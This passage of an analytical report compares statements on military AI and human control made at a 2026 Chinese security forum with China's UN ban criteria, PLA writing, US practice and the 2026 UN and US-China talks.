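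According to Feng and Shen, Al Ketbi proposed that governments set red lines for military AI, companies operating in conflict areas undergo security audits, and experts verify compliance. He also wanted to know who had developed a system, who was using it and for what purpose. An audit would give a buyer some of the information that a seller might withhold. Feng and Shen do not quote him on where the red lines should lie or who would pay the auditors.

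Other speakers wanted a part in making the rules. A former undersecretary of Argentina's defence ministry hoped Latin American countries would join international work on controlling military technology. Peter Pandie, from an Indonesian think tank, told the young officers' and scholars' dialogue that a few technological powers must not settle AI governance behind closed doors, according to Guangming Online. He wanted companies, universities and civil society involved along with governments. Among the dangers he listed were energy use and lost jobs, as well as cyberattacks and deepfakes.

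Demanding a seat in negotiations is different from demanding access to the technology, and access can conflict with restraint. If every small state acquires the drones it wants for its defence, more states will have more autonomous weapons, which is the spread the ICRC warns about. The speakers are not reported to have discussed this conflict. Complaints about an exclusive club also suit Beijing when the audience assumes the club is American, but China would be a member too, as one of the two leading AI powers.

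Lampros Stergioulas, a professor of AI and data science in The Hague, was more worried about the lack of supervision. He told the emerging technologies session that AI could contribute to biological weapons and cyberattacks and that military AI in particular lacked routine oversight. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. Xie quotes him warning at an earlier forum that militarised AI might pose a global threat on the level of nuclear weapons. In 央视新闻's *视频丨太空、AI、核安全……今年他们关注这些议题* (2026), a set of interviews by China's state broadcaster, Stergioulas said that discussion of AI safety had grown over the forums he had attended.

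Michael Zinkanell, who heads an Austrian institute for European and security policy, said the world lacked the collective will to enforce its principles, and doubted that it needed more of them. If he is right, a new treaty may not solve the problem, because governments that ignore existing law may ignore the treaty too. Zinkanell still wanted governments to update agreements to cover digital threats, which he considered as destructive as conventional conflict but less tightly regulated. The ICRC would answer that clear rules also guide developers and buyers before any war begins, when the rules are easier to obey.

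### An allegation about a school

Carlos Branco, a retired Portuguese major general who once headed a division of NATO's international military staff, gave an interview to the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 at the 2026 forum (*北约退役少将：AI尚未在战争中得到全面检验*, 2026). He said the US military had bombed a school during the war with Iran in an operation that AI carried out almost without human supervision. He thought human supervision would probably have prevented the bombing.

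The article does not name the school or the AI system, and it includes no evidence or American response. It also does not report that Branco cited an investigation, so his account of AI's role remains an allegation. Even proof that American forces hit the school would not establish AI's role. An investigator would also have to find out who put the building on a target list, whether software recommended it, and what the people who approved the strike checked.

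Branco's claim that supervision would have helped depends on what the supervisor knew. A supervisor with a recent photograph of children in the yard might have stopped the strike, but one looking at the same outdated map the machine used would probably have approved it. Branco was more cautious about military AI in general, saying that war had not yet fully tested it and that nobody fully understood where its use would lead.

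### What Americans said

The American presence grew in 2026, but there is little on record from the Americans about AI. The Global Times editorial *The continued resumption of China-US security dialogue sends multiple signals* (2026) cites observers who thought the US delegation was more senior than in 2025. Chu mentions a senior Pentagon official but does not quote the official.

The clearest American remark came from David Santoro, president of the Pacific Forum, an American think tank. He told Feng and Shen that AI arms control was not yet possible and that the best option available was dialogue about how each side sees the technology and "what we do with it". Santoro does not speak for the US government. He asked for less than Norov, who wanted a formal system, but a frank exchange about what armies do with AI would provide some of the same information as Norov's notices.

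American participants may have said more at the forum's closed academic meetings, whose subjects included AI and future warfare, according to 澎湃新闻.

### Reuters and the Chinese press

Chu's Reuters story and PLA Daily's report on the parallel sessions both appeared on 17 September 2026 and quote none of the same speakers. Chu quotes Adul, Lauber and Ali. PLA Daily quotes the Chinese researchers Shang Shimin, Guo Xiaobing and Zhao Weibin, as well as Norov and the Indian researcher Ravinder Singh Panwar. Xinhua's report, from the evening before, covers one session and includes its Chinese chairman, Zhao Haitao, along with Stergioulas, Al Ketbi and the Argentine speaker.

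Some of the difference comes from which sessions the reporters attended and when they filed. PLA Daily's reporter went to three parallel sessions on 16 September and filed that day, before Lauber had spoken, so the report's omission of the ICRC is not evidence of censorship. PLA Daily had also printed Xie's mention of Carbonnier two days earlier.

PLA Daily quoted Norov's line about an exclusive club but not his notification proposal or his view that a ban was unrealistic. China.com.cn published both, so they were not off limits to Chinese media. PLA Daily printed nothing from Panwar except praise for the forum as a place to discuss new problems.

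Chu left out every Chinese speaker and mentioned Chinese experts only as part of a group, in a line about specialists from both countries who want guardrails on military AI, including in nuclear weapons. Chu's Reuters report said that Thai and Pakistani officials were worried, but not that a researcher at the PLA's academy had said people were ceding control of technology. *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, put China's defence minister in the headline.

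The two reports also assign responsibility differently. Chu describes China and the United States as the two main drivers of AI and says they are divided over how to control its military use. PLA Daily blames a few unnamed countries and presents China as a responsible power.

Other Chinese coverage gave AI much less space. China Daily's *Stability key to prosperity, stress intl defense officials* (2026) opened with stability and introduced AI through Vice-President Han Zheng's call at the welcome banquet for better rules in emerging fields. Feng and Li's report on the opening day for Global Times did not mention AI.

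## How the forum statements compare with Chinese policy and military writing

Chinese speakers at the forum left "human control" undefined. The Chinese government has been more specific at the United Nations, where it has described the autonomous weapons it would ban. Chinese officers and engineers have also written about the risks of military AI for domestic readers, and they have less reason to reassure those readers than to reassure foreign delegates.

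### What China would ban

The Chinese delegation to the Geneva talks set out five criteria in April 2018, and the government kept them in a working paper it submitted there in 2022. The paper's "unacceptable" weapon has these characteristics:

1. **Lethality:** it carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
3. **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
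4. **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

The natural reading is that a weapon is banned only if it meets all five criteria. Suppose an army releases a drone over a town to attack anything that moves. Nobody supervises it or can recall it, and it does not distinguish soldiers from children. But because its software is fixed and it never learns, it meets only four of the criteria and is not banned.

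The laws of war would still forbid that attack. The drone would not count as "acceptable" under the 2022 paper either, because an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but must stay under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. Some weapons therefore fit neither of the paper's two categories. A drone that hunts only for enemy radars but cannot be called back would also fit neither, and armies are much more likely to want that kind of drone.

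Kania (2020) examined the 2018 version in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, a Brookings Institution study. Kania argued that no army seems to want a weapon it can never stop, and that an indiscriminate weapon would already be illegal. China could therefore support a ban without giving up anything the PLA was developing. Kania connected this to "legal warfare" (法律战), the use of law to constrain and discredit opponents while avoiding legal limits on one's own actions.

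The argument about the definition applies equally to the 2022 paper. The argument about motive is weaker, because a diplomat might propose a narrow ban to embarrass the United States or because the other military powers would reject a wider one.

### Two official statements from 2026

On 11 March 2026 the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that humans must keep primacy in military AI and control all "relevant" weapon systems. Experts at the forum used almost the same words six months later. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), Jiang was answering a journalist's question about reports that the US Department of War wanted technology companies to allow unrestricted military use of their AI, and that American forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran.

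Jiang objected to letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" and to giving algorithms power over life and death. "Excessively" is as vague as "relevant". If an officer accepts nine out of ten targets a program suggests, the program may have too much influence or may be good at finding targets. Jiang was criticising another country's armed forces, and Xinhua does not quote him on the PLA's own rules.

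A month earlier, China and the United States had both declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain. Of the 85 countries taking part, 35 signed, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Both governments had endorsed a similar text at the first such summit, in The Hague in 2023, but China did not endorse the 2024 document from Seoul, which the United States supported.

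The head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry, told the summit that countries should give up their obsession with absolute military advantage. Li also said China would advance military intelligentization, avoid an AI arms race and keep its policy transparent. The ministry's summary, as Geopolitechs reproduces it, gives no reason why China declined to sign.

Jin Liang, a reporter for the newspaper Beijing Daily, did give reasons for China not to sign the declaration. Jin wrote that China doubted vague principles such as "responsible use", saw nothing in the text to offset the lead of countries that had started early, and needed room to develop its own military AI. Jin also called the declaration too weak to be worth signing. That is hard to reconcile with the need for room, since such a weak text would hardly have limited any country's development.

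Jin also cited the lag between technology and rules, which Xie Siqiang called the "speed deficit". Xie used it to argue for starting work on rules sooner, while Jin used it to explain why two governments had refused to sign some rules.

### What Chinese experts write for each other

The best survey of Chinese writing for specialists is *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and closely studied the 59 that discussed obstacles to building or using it. Twenty of the 59 had authors from the PLA or its academies, 16 came from the defence industry and 12 from civilian universities. The other 11 had authors from elsewhere or gave no affiliation. Bresnick recorded the problems each article raised and any remedies it proposed.

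Many of the authors thought the PLA was behind the American military in AI. They worried about:

- collecting and managing military data
- making good enough sensors
- keeping networks secure and communications working in a major war
- weak technical standards and testing
- whether commanders could trust the systems at all

Many of the writers also feared that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians, or fire on China's own troops. Chinese speakers voiced similar fears at the forum in 2026, but the writers had expressed them years earlier, in Chinese, to other Chinese specialists. Over three-quarters of the 59 articles appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies.

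Bresnick points out most of the study's limits. Some authors had no access to secret programmes, and censorship or career concerns may have removed the sharpest criticism. Bresnick also counted a recommendation to develop something as a sign that the PLA lacked it, which is sensible but will sometimes be wrong. Because the 59 articles were selected for discussing obstacles, they can't show how common such doubts are among Chinese experts. The sample ends in 2022, before most of today's AI systems existed.

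Much of this literature discusses how China could fix its problems and catch up, and the same articles often express enthusiasm for drone swarms and faster targeting. Engineers who worry that a system is unreliable usually want to improve it, so sincere doubts about today's AI can still lead the PLA to build more of it.

### PLA Daily in 2026

PLA Daily is less private than a technical journal because its editors know that foreigners read it. But its main readers are Chinese soldiers, and its articles on AI from the second half of 2026 differ in emphasis from its coverage of the forum.

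On 19 August, four weeks before the forum, PLA Daily published an article by Kong Rui, Chen Xiaoqian and Sun Penghao on "military agents" (军事智能体), their term for intelligent weapons and the algorithms and rules that run them. They want the PLA to build such agents faster. They name three defining features: agents act autonomously, work in networks or swarms, and evolve by improving their own algorithms through combat.

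China's UN paper also lists evolution as one of five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. The three authors' recommendation does not strictly contradict the paper, which refers to evolution beyond human expectations and requires a weapon to have all five characteristics. But they write that greater autonomy makes an agent less predictable, so the weapon they recommend may well exceed expectations. It would still not count as unacceptable under the paper's criteria if it had a working off switch.

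The authors warn that an agent's misjudgment could set off a catastrophic chain reaction, and that nobody may know who is responsible when an agent decides to kill. They also fear that officers who rely on agents will lose their own skills, so that an army whose systems fail could suddenly be unable to fight. Shang Shimin described a similar gradual loss at the forum, in a remark about unknowingly ceding control.

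To reduce the risks, they propose safety valves in the design, ethical red lines, a clear division of responsibility between people and machines, and better training for commanders. They want a human "in the loop" but do not specify which decisions that person makes. They do not mention a treaty or talks with other countries. They compare abandoning the technology to giving up food for fear of choking, and consider that a worse mistake than ignoring the risks. They also expect faster decisions to determine who wins, so the speed that worried speakers at the forum is one of their main reasons for building agents.

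Zhang Xicheng was blunter in PLA Daily on 25 November. He compared intelligent warfare to a quiz question that goes to whoever answers first, and wrote that failing to answer was the greatest risk. He argued that an army that does not come first ends up on the defensive. This is hard to reconcile with Li Chijiang's promise to stay out of an arms race, although Zhang was writing a commentary to motivate troops and Li was stating government policy. Zhang also complained that some units with new equipment still commanded by old habits, which suggests that the PLA uses less AI in practice than its slogans imply.

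Two other articles were more cautious. According to PLA Daily's summary, one on 5 November argued that AI had hidden uncertainty at every stage of command rather than removing it. This resembles the forum's warnings about AI hallucinations and misjudged information. The other, in PLA Daily on 3 December, argued that humans cannot be replaced in decisions about war because they understand complicated situations, make value judgments and bear final responsibility.

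### Orders and equipment

Xi Jinping, who chairs the Central Military Commission, told the Communist Party's congress in 2017 to speed up military intelligentization. In July 2026 he gave an instruction to build an intelligent military system. Xi's orders bind the PLA, unlike conference speeches.

The PLA has been buying and testing AI and uncrewed equipment for years. According to Bresnick, earlier CSET research found that it was acquiring AI for intelligence analysis, information warfare, maintenance, navigation and target recognition. Kania writes that the PLA had reportedly converted older tanks to run by remote control or with some autonomy, and that an underwater glider took part in exercises in the South China Sea in 2018. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, two weeks before that year's forum, the PLA displayed uncrewed aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots.

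None of this establishes how autonomous the machines are. A drone's appearance in a parade shows only that it exists, and perhaps that the PLA wants others to know about it. As of 2020, Kania had found no direct evidence that the PLA had fielded a weapon that fully met the PLA dictionary's definition of an "AI weapon", one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys targets.

### Diplomacy or real concern

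Chinese talk of human control at the forum can be read as diplomacy that constrains nothing. The five criteria strongly support this reading because they would ban almost no weapon that an army wants. China's refusal to sign in A Coruña, Xi's instruction and the timing of Jiang's statement, which answered a question about American conduct, also support it. Kania also knew of no Chinese equivalent to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. China could most easily weaken this reading by publishing any internal PLA rule on who must approve a strike.

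The other reading is that the worries are sincere, since Chinese experts also express them at home. Bresnick's articles are the best evidence for this, and the August article on military agents also supports it. That article urges the PLA to build the technology faster, so there would have been little reason to invent a danger of losing control.

Both readings can be right because they are about different things. The first is about what China has agreed to give up, which is very little. The second is about what some Chinese officers and engineers believe. There is fairly good evidence that they fear errors, loss of control and accidental escalation, but weaker evidence that they share the forum's more diplomatic ideas. The August article proposes safer weapons and better commanders, both of which the PLA would provide by itself. An officer who agrees with the article could sincerely warn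 foreigners about AI without wanting a treaty that limits the PLA.

Domestic Chinese writing on military AI risks also does not prove that anyone acts on it. Bresnick does not claim that the writers have influence in the PLA. Stronger evidence would come from practice, such as a weapon that the PLA delayed because it failed a safety test, or an exercise in which officers had to reject a machine's wrong recommendation.

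### The same test for the United States

American practice also differs from American statements. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is as open to interpretation as China's "relevant". But the directive is public, so American lawyers and legislators can ask whether the armed forces follow it.

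The practice is harder to judge. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, cites investigative journalists as reporting that the US military aims for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If a hundred officers shared that work, each would have six minutes per decision, while ten officers would have 36 seconds each. Both arrangements keep a human involved, but an officer with 36 seconds could do little more than glance at the screen.

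The United States is more open than China about refusing legal limits. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. If a ban followed the five criteria, the Chinese and American positions would leave their armies almost equally free, even though China's support for a ban sounds better than American opposition.

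### Where the talks stand

The UN talks reached a decision on 21 November 2026, at the Geneva review conference of the convention that covers such weapons. More than 100 states wanted a new law, and the Red Cross had hoped for treaty negotiations, but the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. After an all-night session, they agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. The experts have two years to draft it, according to The Science Diplomat.

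CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the talks' weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The Guardian's account, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, puts most of the blame on Russian stalling and lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. This is weak evidence against the view that China only wants to avoid rules. But China risked little by taking that position while Russia was certain to block a binding mandate, and it could still insist on its narrow definition when drafting begins.

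China and the United States have also been talking outside the forum. In a speech in New York in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a new round of dialogue on AI, with direct channels so that either side could warn the other of a serious AI incident, Sputnik reported. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) adds that Washington wanted to exchange standards for testing large models. These aims concern AI in general. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. In Phoenix TV's account, he offered cooperation on technology but did not mention AI.

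Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described would cover a wider range of military decisions.

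How much wider the agreement is depends on which of Bessent's phrases is used. He spoke of "any military decisions", but also of "major military actions" and of not launching a "major military operation" without a human. Under the narrower wording, a president's order to start a campaign would satisfy the agreement, even if drones then chose every target. This account comes from Bessent, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

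Some experts would prefer China and the United States to go further by themselves. Yang's *‘Machine warfare is coming’* describes a lecture in Beijing by Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute. Geiss considered a global convention unrealistic for now and suggested that the two countries discuss a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, replied that the two countries should lead in making the rules and not wait for Europe. Zhou's view is in tension with the position expressed at the forum that all countries must write the rules together.

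Bessent's warning channel resembles the notices about high-risk military AI that Vladimir Norov proposed at the forum two months earlier. Neither Sputnik nor Phoenix TV connects the two, and none of the reports on Shenzhen or Geneva traces a proposal to the forum. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because officials in Washington or Beijing could have taken the idea directly from the Cold War agreements on nuclear accidents.
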